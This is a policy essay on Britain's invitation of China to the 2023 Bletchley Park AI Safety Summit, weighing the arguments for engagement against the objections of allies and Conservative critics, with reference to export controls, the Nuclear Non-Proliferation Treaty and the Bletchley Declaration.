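# China's Invitation to the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: Arguments, Results and Costs

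## The summit and how the invitation came about

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It took place at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June, his office described it as a gathering of "like-minded countries", the government's phrase for states that share Britain's political values and security interests. By September the government had invited China, though several allied governments and part of Sunak's Conservative Party would have preferred it not to.

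China accepted the invitation, attended, and signed the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk that 28 countries and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023. In November 2024, a smaller group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). It links their AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China was not among the founders. Much of the argument over the invitation is about how to interpret China's signing of the declaration and its absence from the Network's founding a year later.

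### Frontier AI, and the bodies that write rules for it

The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the agenda mostly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, so a frontier model of 2023 is not one now. In autumn 2023 the term covered mainly the large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in text) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*.

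The organisers focused the summit on misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of its builders. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation largely to other international processes, where they said work was already under way. They also limited the event to around 100 participants.

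Both choices mattered for China's invitation. The government wrote of combating misuse "by non-state actors", and Beijing and London might understandably both worry about a terrorist with a capable model. States' own use of AI, in surveillance or in weapons, would have been much harder to discuss, and it was not on the agenda. With so few seats, every invitation was also a visible decision.

Governments that want common rules for such models can work through clubs, which choose their members, or universal forums, which are open to all states. The G7 is a club made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is another club, with 38 members that are mostly rich democracies. The main universal forum is the United Nations, where China has a permanent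 seat on the Security Council. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and Western governments did most of their work on AI rules through those two bodies in 2023.

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, summarises them as a statement that AI should be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. Britain sat on the working groups that developed them, and British officials still drew on them in guidance in 2023. China did not take part in the drafting, but a month after the OECD adopted the principles, it endorsed a non-binding set drawn from them as a member of the G20.

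China also had no part in the newer effort, the G7's Hiroshima Process. VOV World reported in *UK to host world's first conference on AI* that the G7 leaders, at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, called for global standards for safe and reliable AI and agreed to set up a ministerial forum. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley meeting opened, the G7 published the resulting voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

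The summit was new and had no membership rules yet, so it offered an unusual opening. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim thought it might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance, as they wrote in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

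Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that he then had allies in mind. It said he would stress to President Biden the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" in building an international framework, and that the summit would build on talks at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. It mentioned China only once, when ranking Britain third in AI behind the United States and China. According to the news site Space War, Sunak's spokesman told reporters that the summit would gather "like-minded countries", and denied that it was a counterweight to authoritarian uses of AI by states such as China and Russia.

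Within a day, Conservative MPs objected to that guest list. Devlin (2023), in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, quoted two Conservative committee chairs. Tobias Ellwood, of the defence committee, said that Britain "absolutely" should invite China. Alicia Kearns, of the foreign affairs committee, wanted a better understanding of Chinese capabilities and an attempt at global standards. The earliest public pressure on Sunak from senior Conservatives over China was therefore to invite it, although later accounts tend to describe a party at odds with the invitation, and many of its members did oppose it.

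That summer Sunak appeared before the Liaison Committee, the panel of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister. One member asked whether the conference would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear body to which China and Russia both belong. Sunak replied that an equivalent for AI was a long way off and that it was sensible to talk with like-minded countries "in the first instance", as reported in The Independent's *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says*. His wording left some room to include other countries later.

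On 10 August the government named Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, and Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, as the Prime Minister's representatives to run the preparations. The law firm Akin noted in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that the summit still had no final date or guest list, and that it was an open question whether Britain would let China take part "in some form".

In mid-August, Bloomberg reported debate over whether to invite China, because its different approach to regulation might put a global framework out of reach (the report is relayed in SiliconANGLE's *UK AI summit plans progress, event now expected in the fall* (2023)). Politico followed with a story that Sumability summarized in a short digest. The digest, *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, says Britain was looking for a way to include Beijing despite resistance from Japan,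 the United States and the European Union, possibly by limiting it to policy discussions. If that is right, the idea of letting China into part of the event was circulating weeks before the government acknowledged any invitation.

James Cleverly travelled to Beijing on 30 August, the first visit there by a British foreign secretary in more than five years. He met Vice President Han Zheng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, and raised subjects including cyber security and Hong Kong's National Security Law, according to CBBC Focus, the magazine of the China-Britain Business Council.

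### The spying arrest

In September, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. He said he was completely innocent. The story put the government's policy of engagement under attack, and some Conservative backbenchers demanded that Sunak formally classify China as a "threat". HuffPost UK reported that Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

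In April 2024 prosecutors charged the researcher, Christopher Cash, and a second man, Christopher Berry, under the Official Secrets Act 1911 with passing politically sensitive information to a Chinese intelligence agent. Both denied wrongdoing, and China called the case a fabrication. The Crown Prosecution Service dropped the charges on 15 September 2025, a month before the trial was due to start, according to Malay Mail (2025). It said the evidential standard for the offence was "no longer met", as quoted in The Week's *UK drops charges against 2 men accused of spying for China* (2025). The lawyer Nick Vamos explained in the Law Gazette that the prosecution had concluded it could no longer prove an intention to share information with "an enemy".

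That outcome set off a separate political row over whether ministers or officials had failed to supply the evidence. On 24 October 2025 the Director of Public Prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson (2025), wrote to the chairs of four parliamentary committees about why the prosecution had stopped. In September 2023, critics of the invitation could point to the arrest, and nobody could have known then that it would never lead to a conviction. The arrest alone made the timing of the invitation awkward.

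### Confirmation, chips and acceptance

Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while shutting out one of the leading AI nations. *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that when journalists asked Sunak's official spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded, he did not say yes. He called China an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and said that it was right to engage only where that served the British public. In effect, the government had replaced "like-minded" with British interest as the test for admission, without quite announcing the change. A few days later, the Financial Times described the summit as having "initially" been for like-minded countries only.

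Downing Street would not say whether it had invited President Xi Jinping himself, and left Beijing to choose its representative. At the UN General Assembly that week, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. It was Black and Clifford's job to persuade Beijing to attend and to sign a common text, and they spent weeks on it. Ritchie and colleagues write that there was real uncertainty over whether China would accept at all.

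The setting made their work harder. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, the US government tightened its export controls on the chips that companies need to train advanced AI models. It had first imposed these controls in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) sets out the changes:

- A chip now fell under the controls if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density" (roughly, computing power for a given area of chip), so that designers could not slip under the limit with a workaround.
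- Sellers needed a licence to export controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China. This closed off purchases through foreign subsidiaries.
- Two Chinese developers of advanced chips, with their subsidiaries 13 entities in all, went onto the Entity List, the US register of organisations to which exports need special permission.

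US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo justified the rules by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. Two weeks later she attended the Bletchley summit, as did Alibaba and Tencent, two of the Chinese companies whose purchases the licence rule covered. Beijing was considering a British invitation to discuss the dangers of frontier AI while the United States, Britain's closest ally, was restricting the hardware needed to build it.

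China accepted the invitation anyway. Dowden said so on BBC Radio 4 on 26 October but added, "we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). A delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended on 1 November. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that Wu was also in the leaders' meetings on the second day, which nobody publicly acknowledged at the time.

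### Who took part, and why the counts differ

The declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union. Sixteen of the countries are members of the OECD: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other twelve are Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

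Most of the confusion over the number of signatories comes from how the EU is counted. "28 countries and the EU" is correct, and so are the "29 signatories" of Ritchie and colleagues, who count the EU as one of them. Errors in both directions are common. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gives 29 countries "as well as the EU", which seems to count the EU twice. A summary line in the UK government's own press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), includes the EU among the 28, while the body of the release gives 28 countries plus the EU. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

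The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees, dated 31 October, names 27 governments besides the host, including New Zealand but not Chile. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the same 27 in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023). However, the declaration lists Chile, and RNZ reported that New Zealand had no representative at the summit. The attendance lists most likely don't reflect a late change. The declaration is the better source for which states endorsed it.

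The non-government Chinese guests on the attendance list included Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

China was one of a dozen countries at Bletchley from outside the OECD, and the only one whose invitation caused a dispute. The summit was much broader than any of the Western clubs but much narrower than the UN, which has 193 members. Russia did not attend. Britain chose every guest, so the summit was an unusual kind of club by the definition above.

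### Four views and three questions

British ministers and others who favoured the invitation argued that an agreement on frontier AI would mean little without one of the countries leading its development. Opponents, including officials in allied governments and Conservatives such as former prime minister Liz Truss, argued that democracies should agree among themselves before bringing in a rival. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes Truss's letter to Sunak. The British government settled on a compromise in which China would join part of the summit and sign a broad declaration, while a smaller group would handle the more sensitive business. Other critics thought the summit too exclusive even with China attending. They included a Chinese analyst who complained in the Global Times of a "small circle" of US allies, and an essayist at Media@LSE, a London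 School of Economics blog.

These views differ on three questions, all of which now have evidence that was unavailable in 2023. The first is whether China's signature led to any agreement on frontier risk. The second is why China is outside the Network. The founders may have kept it out, Beijing may have stayed away, or China may have had no suitable body to send. The third is how much including China reduced trust between Britain and its allies and the depth of agreements, meaning how specific and demanding they are and how much sensitive information the parties share.

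## The case for inviting China

In mid-2023, before Britain had settled its guest list, Garfinkel and Heim set out the fullest case for inviting China. They drew it from a small expert workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held without government involvement. Several attendees wanted China at the summit and one did not, and Garfinkel and Heim said they were not reporting a consensus. They argued that unsafe Chinese models would endanger everyone, that few other forums would include China, that Chinese policy would soon become harder to influence, and that Beijing would more readily adopt rules it had helped to write. Ministers defending the invitation that autumn relied mostly on the argument about danger.

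### A danger that crosses borders

Garfinkel and Heim wrote that China could threaten the security of all other states if it did not adopt responsible safety policies. In a newspaper column that October, *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, Alex Petropoulos argued that people can copy a dangerous model cheaply and misuse it anywhere, so everyone is "only as safe as the least cautious developer" allows.

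Ministers made much the same argument. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, that AI "does not respect borders". UK Parliament's *China* (2023), the government's written answer to an MP, repeats word for word Cleverly's September argument about keeping the British public safe. The MP had asked what assessment the technology department had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The answer gives reasons for inviting China but mentions no assessment.

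The case for inviting China would be weaker if the West could stop it from building such models, as the United States was trying to do. Garfinkel and Heim thought that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would "probably only delay" China. Petropoulos wrote that developers were getting about 2.5 times more out of existing chips every year, so a model that took 1,000 advanced chips to train would take only 64 three years later. American developers gain from the same efficiencies, so his figures don't show that China would catch up. They do suggest that it would eventually reach any given level of capability. That is enough for the argument, because a model that can help a terrorist make a pathogen is dangerous even if American developers have a better one.

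In 2023 the danger was still mostly in the future. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, said it was "so important" to invite China because it was one of the two major developers of frontier models (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). But he said ChatGPT sometimes outperformed ErnieBot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, even on prompts in Chinese.

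If Garfinkel and Heim were right, Chinese developers should reach dangerous capabilities some time after American ones, despite the controls. China's absence from the summit would have mattered much less if the controls kept Chinese developers far below that level.

### Why this summit, and why in 2023

The G7, the OECD and meetings called by the United States would all leave China out by default. The UN would include it, but Garfinkel and Heim expected "structural constraints" to slow the UN down. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week after the summit that UN processes "traditionally take a long time". Britain wanted a scientific report on AI within six months, and he doubted that it could rely on the UN's newly announced advisory body to produce one that quickly.

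This part of the case is right that China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it is less clear that the opening was rare. The United States and China could also talk directly, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that he saw the summits as a complement to such talks and to the G7. If Bletchley was a rare chance, we would expect that in the next year or two no other forum produced a text on frontier risk backed by both countries.

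The workshop's attendees also wanted the summit to become an annual event, and South Korea and France did agree to host the next two. This is in tension with the urgency of inviting China to Bletchley, which needs another justification if a country that missed the first summit could have come to a later one.

Garfinkel and Heim saw a reason to invite China in what they called the "plasticity" of Chinese AI policy. They thought Beijing was still forming its views on advanced AI. Once it had written rules and made policy statements, it would have positions to defend and be harder for outsiders to influence. As a sign of Chinese interest, they pointed to the prominent Chinese academics who had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. One attendee, the GovAI researcher Fynn Heide, argued that the summit could influence China for the better.

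However, much of Chinese AI policy was already settled in 2023. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* points out that China had regulated faster than the United States, the EU or Britain. It had issued rules on recommendation algorithms and, in July 2023, rules on chatbots and synthetic images. Clifford told the MPs that China's rules were much stricter than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to lock its models down. The plasticity argument is more convincing if limited to frontier risks, because Beijing had detailed rules on what a chatbot could say but far fewer on models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape their developers' control.

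Clifford found people in Beijing willing to talk about those risks. In *Matt Clifford*, an interview with Schneider, he recalled a presentation at the Beijing Academy of AI that covered autonomous replication (models copying themselves) and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the same terms Western researchers used. He said the visit was more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone on his team had probably expected.

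The opportunity to engage China while its policy was still flexible may already have been shrinking. On 18 October, two weeks before the summit, President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chatham House interpreted as partly a response to the American chip controls. Garfinkel and Heim had expected this kind of independent policy statement to reduce China's flexibility.

Garfinkel and Heim thought the timing mattered because China was still making up its mind, whereas Clifford thought China signed because it was in a weak position. He told Schneider that China "felt very behind" in late 2023, when the export controls seemed to be working. A few months later Huawei's chips had improved and China's confidence had returned, and he was unsure whether Britain could have got even the Bletchley text by May. If Clifford is right, the controls might have helped persuade China to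 take part, but China would also have less reason to keep to the text once it felt stronger.

If the plasticity argument is correct, China's positions on frontier risk should have become more fixed after 2023 and should show some influence from Bletchley. If they kept shifting for another year or two, inviting China to a later summit might have worked about as well.

### Rules that China helped to write

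Garfinkel and Heim also thought that China would be more likely to adopt a global framework if it could legitimately see itself as a "co-creator". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told O'Callaghan in August 2023 (*Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*) that a summit without China might make matters worse, because Beijing could conclude that the West was trying to weaponise AI against it.

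China's history with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful test of the case for inviting it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all its other members promise not to acquire such weapons. China called it discriminatory and did not join until March 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator at the treaty's 1995 review conference, said China had refused because other countries concluded the treaty before the People's Republic joined the UN, and China had no hand in it (Heilmann 2016, *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*).

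This is good evidence for Garfinkel and Heim because the treaty's terms favoured China, which had tested a bomb in 1964 and was one of the five recognised nuclear powers. But its lack of a role in the drafting was probably not its only reason for staying out until 1992. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, stresses that China sided with the Third World against the nuclear monopoly of the two superpowers. France, which had a UN seat throughout, also stayed out until 1992.

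China also eventually joined the treaty without getting it rewritten, although it attached a statement of reservations. Sha attributed the change to Deng Xiaoping's opening of China to the world and to a series of arms control agreements that made the trend clear. China's endorsement of the OECD-derived AI principles at the G20 is a smaller example, though those principles required little of it.

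China seems to sign agreements sooner and more willingly when it has helped draft them, though it does not reject every text it did not write. If the same holds for AI, we would expect China to have cited and built on the texts it signed, and to have kept its distance from those drafted without it. That distance alone would be weak evidence, because a country may also stay out of a group that never invited it.

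### The non-proliferation comparison

Trager drew a different argument from the same treaty. He told Henshall that the United States and China could cooperate on common interests without transforming their overall relationship, as Washington and Moscow had done in 1968. He pointed out that nobody would call relations between those two good. Trager also led GovAI's work on international governance, so his support is not entirely independent of the workshop's.

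History supports him on this point. The United States submitted a first draft of the treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later. By August 1967 they had submitted identical texts, and they signed the treaty in July 1968, during the Vietnam War. They agreed because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

The comparison works fairly well for misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, argues that no government wants a terrorist to be able to develop a bioweapon easily, whichever country built the model. The comparison works less well for loss of control, because the superpowers mainly restricted other countries and kept their own arsenals, while the most advanced AI models come from the leading countries. To reduce that risk, the United States and China would have to restrain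 their own developers.

Verification is another difference. Under the treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material, which they can measure. Even then, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no "equivalent of naval tonnage" and that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules. Advanced chips are probably the closest thing AI has to a countable material. But if Petropoulos's efficiency figures are right, a fixed limit on chips would permit more capable models every year.

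This matters less for the Bletchley Declaration, which set no limits that would require inspections. The 1968 treaty is a good reason to think that rivals can negotiate, but a much weaker reason to expect that talks on AI would lead to enforceable limits.

Opponents of the invitation could also cite the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Petropoulos wrote that shutting China out would be like disinviting the Soviets from nuclear arms talks, but the treaty went ahead without China, which joined 24 years later. Supporters can answer that AI moves too fast to wait that long.

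### Being in the room and changing conduct

Supporters of the invitation argued that China should attend the summit and, more ambitiously, that attending would change what China did.

Sunak's main defence, made in his Royal Society speech, was that any serious AI strategy had to involve "at least trying" to bring in the leading powers, which allows for the attempt to fail. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that no set of rules could properly be called global without China's signature. Horsfall went furthest in separating the case for inviting China from the question of whether it would keep its commitments. He quoted Liz Truss's objection that nobody reasonable expected China to abide by what it agreed, conceded that this "may well be true", and still thought Britain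 was right to invite it.

Garfinkel and Heim were more ambitious, and so was Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. In UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023), he warned that a snub could produce a "bipolar world" in how countries approached frontier risk. He told the newspaper City A.M., in *UK minister*, that having a Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world "would not be safe". He thought it very possible to bring everyone to a shared view of the risks.

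Clifford's position was somewhere in between. He told Schneider that holding the conversation without at least inviting China would not have been credible, and that Britain had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin". He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as Western countries, though the standards might align over time.

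The modest claim is easier to defend, but it does not fully support the reason Cleverly gave. If attending did not change how China developed AI, it is hard to see how the invitation kept the British public safer. The invitation could still have been worthwhile for other reasons. Clifford said China was keen to send academics and companies, and he thought the summit created relationships that would not otherwise have existed. Those relationships might eventually improve safety, but only if they influence what someone builds or how a government regulates it.

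In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given on the summit's second day, Sunak (2023) said that the people who had opposed inviting China, and those who had said Britain could never get an agreement with it, "were wrong". China's signature proved the second group wrong, but not Truss, who had expected China to break whatever it agreed to.

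## The case for settling matters among allies first

Allied governments and British Conservatives objected to inviting China. The Conservatives spoke openly, while allied officials mostly spoke to reporters anonymously. Some critics wanted democracies to agree among themselves before anyone negotiated with Beijing. Others doubted that an agreement with Beijing was worth having.

### What the allies reportedly wanted

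In August 2023 Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that Japan wanted democracies to agree among themselves before bringing China in, and that American and EU officials would have preferred China not to attend. A spokesperson for the US National Security Council later said that the United States was "fine with China attending". The US government may have changed its position once it learned that China would join only part of the summit, or the unnamed officials may have spoken for only some of the administration.

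EU officials' on-the-record statements that autumn were friendlier to talks with China. On 20 September, a day after Cleverly confirmed the invitation, ANSA (2023) reported on a visit to Beijing by Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission. She stressed the need to engage China in "designing effective governance at the multilateral level". The South China Morning Post's *EU digital boss will pitch AI global governing body* reported that EU officials briefing journalists on the trip listed biohazards, cyber risks and extinction as subjects on which talks involving China would be useful. The Bletchley summit's subjects were very similar. But neither Jourová nor the officials were talking about Britain's guest list, and the EU could have wanted its own talks with Beijing while disliking the British plan.

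Japan seems not to have objected on the record. *AI Diplomacy*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, describes the country's approach as cooperation with like-minded countries and the Global South, which fits the reported preference without confirming it. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida joined the summit online and said he would like to work closely with such efforts, according to the Government of Japan (2024). Japan chaired the G7 that year, and on 30 October, six weeks after the invitation became public, the G7 leaders wrote that they looked forward to the summit.

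"Allied objections" therefore means reported reluctance. No ally is known to have formally protested, and Japan, the United States and the EU all signed the declaration alongside China. That doesn't show they were happy about China's invitation, since governments rarely criticise an ally's guest list in public and can easily agree to a polite sentence in a G7 statement.

### The Conservative critics

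The critics in Sunak's own party are much better documented. On 11 September, while the spying arrest was in the news, Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing has sanctioned, opposed China's attendance in Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023). He later called the invitation "astonishing", according to *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023). He said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

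Truss wrote to Sunak on 26 October and posted the letter on X. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes it at length. She argued that the Chinese state had "used and abused technology" to oppress millions of people, and that it saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She wrote that Britain's 2020 decision to remove Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, from its 5G networks should have guided the guest list. She also said that no reasonable person expected China to keep its agreements, and asked Sunak to reconsider the invitation. China had already accepted, so withdrawing the invitation would have meant publicly turning it away six days before the summit.

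Outside Parliament, the investment firm Air Street argued against the invitation in its essay *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*. It said democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, especially when they had not yet agreed on many of the issues among themselves.

Even the Conservatives who wanted a tougher China policy were divided over the invitation. Bob Seely, one of them and a member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, told Forrest and Devlin that it was "broadly good news".

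### Agreeing first, then negotiating

Japan reportedly held that democracies should settle their own aims before negotiating with China. They could then negotiate from a common position. If China took part from the start, they might end up with only what Beijing would accept, with no stronger text of their own to fall back on.

Air Street was right that the democracies had not yet agreed. When Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reported to the Commons a week after the summit, MPs reminded her that the United States had just issued an extensive executive order and that the EU was finalising its AI Act. She replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), that Britain should not rush to legislate. But the three were choosing different kinds of law and might have taken years to agree, so it is hard to say how long China should have waited.

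MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee had discussed a compromise the week before the summit (*Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy*, 2023). Seely asked whether Britain should cooperate closely with like-minded countries and seek more general principles with China and Russia. Corneliu Bjola, who studies diplomacy at Oxford, answered that such close cooperation was already happening, for example in agreements on data. He had earlier called the G7's Hiroshima Process and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council "good formats that have to be pursued". He also warned of a split between authoritarian and democratic rules.

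Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, gave the committee a reason not to leave China until later. She said that China and Russia had been very successful at using the UN to pursue their own aims on the regulation of cyberspace, and could do the same with AI if Britain did not foster a dialogue. China had announced its own AI governance initiative only the week before. But she also thought that one way to counter Chinese proposals was to add detail to vague principles, because Beijing and London meant different things by "risk". Like-minded countries could do much of that work among themselves, before or alongside a summit with China.

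The Hiroshima Process is a working example of allies going first. The G7 agreed its texts in 2023, and a wider "Friends Group" for countries that supported the spirit of the process followed in May 2024. The group first met face to face in Tokyo in February 2025, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Matsuo Yutaka, who chairs the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, called it a great achievement that the G7 had managed "a certain level of specificity". He advises the government whose project he was praising, but specificity is what supporters of this approach hope to gain. The drawback is that countries joining later support texts that others wrote, and Garfinkel and Heim expected China to resist such frameworks.

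The G7 had already published its code when the Bletchley summit opened, so the allies did settle something first. The disagreement was about how much more they should have settled. If Japan's reported view was right, texts that allies wrote alone should have more depth than those they wrote with China, and China should later accept something close to the allied version. The first prediction is fairly easy to check, but the second is harder because nobody said how long China's acceptance should take.

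### What delegates could not discuss

Before the British government had settled the guest list, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote in Project Syndicate that the trade-off in inviting China was "obvious". A global approach without China would probably have a limited impact, but China's presence "would inevitably change the agenda". The summit, she argued, could no longer address governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance, or any other controversial issue that concerned democratic governments.

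People who wanted China there accepted much of this. Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, argued for the invitation in an opinion piece but conceded that tension between China and the United States would keep military AI "off the agenda", according to UKTN (2023). Garfinkel and Heim wrote that having Chinese officials in the room might make delegates less free to explore some topics, increase discord and make other governments less keen to take part. They suggested that Britain ask the other likely participants for their views, which makes the anonymous briefings to Politico more relevant than they might seem.

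Surveillance and military AI were missing from the agenda, but a summit on frontier AI might well have left them out even if only allies had come. Some allies would probably also have disliked discussing their own military programmes.

An exchange in the Commons after the summit shows how the question of hostile states could go unanswered. The Labour MP Stephen Doughty asked Donelan whether the government was urgently assessing how such states were already weaponising AI. She replied, without mentioning hostile states, that misuse was one of the three kinds of risk discussed at Bletchley and that AI could amplify existing dangers such as biochemical warfare.

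Garfinkel and Heim thought that side meetings and other venues would partly solve the problem, and Britain did keep China out of the session on testing models. Separate meetings protect candour between allies fairly well, but they do much less for someone who wanted the summit's public declaration to condemn AI surveillance, because allies cannot privately add those words to a text that China also has to sign. If the candour argument is right, joint texts will leave out how states themselves use AI, and allies will move their sensitive discussions elsewhere. The argument would be wrong, or at least much weaker, if governments spoke just as openly and covered the same subjects with China present.

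### Espionage and Huawei

Truss's Huawei comparison drew on years of British warnings about Chinese technology, several of which Chatham House listed. The National Cyber Strategy had described China's technical development as likely to be the biggest single influence on Britain's cyber security in the years ahead. In 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together for the first time to warn about China's growing technical capabilities. Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed actors for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. Many Conservatives must have seen the spying arrest as part of the same pattern.

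The comparison was especially awkward for Oliver Dowden, who had taken the Huawei decision as digital secretary and by October 2023 was defending the invitation as deputy prime minister. But the cases differ, because Huawei's equipment would have been inside the national phone network for years, whereas a delegate at a two-day summit learns only what other people say or show there. The comparison fits much better if governments are discussing how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, since those tests draw on secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats.

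Seely saw a smaller danger, that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but he still didn't want to shut China out before the conversation had started. The government's written answer to Parliament described its general approach as protecting British institutions and infrastructure, aligning with partners, and engaging where this was in the national interest. These aims are reasonable, but the answer doesn't explain what ministers would do if partners thought engagement made them less safe.

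People who oppose Chinese participation on security grounds expect it to expose sensitive information or, more likely, to make governments share less of it. Reduced sharing would be hard to see from outside, because an ally that trusts Britain a little less may just hold back a technical finding.

### Whether China would keep its word

Truss's claim that China would not abide by an agreement was a stronger objection than her point about Huawei, because it would apply even if nothing leaked from the summit. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, gave Henshall a reason to doubt China's compliance. China was doing leading research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, which he said was "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in many of the international agreements it signed. Donelan said the signatories at Bletchley agreed on protecting human rights, privacy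 and data. Weeks earlier, Jourová had raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang with her Chinese hosts.

China's motives for taking part were also unclear. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the authorities do not usually welcome such petitions, so he would not be surprised if the academics had cleared it with officials first. He thought official approval might mean that Beijing was worried about the risks, or that joining the safety discussion helped it in other ways, such as by gaining time to develop its own AI.

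Donelan went a little further than Sunak had at the summit. She told the Commons that sceptics had also been wrong to predict that China would not agree to continue collaborating. But China's agreement was only another promise, made a week earlier.

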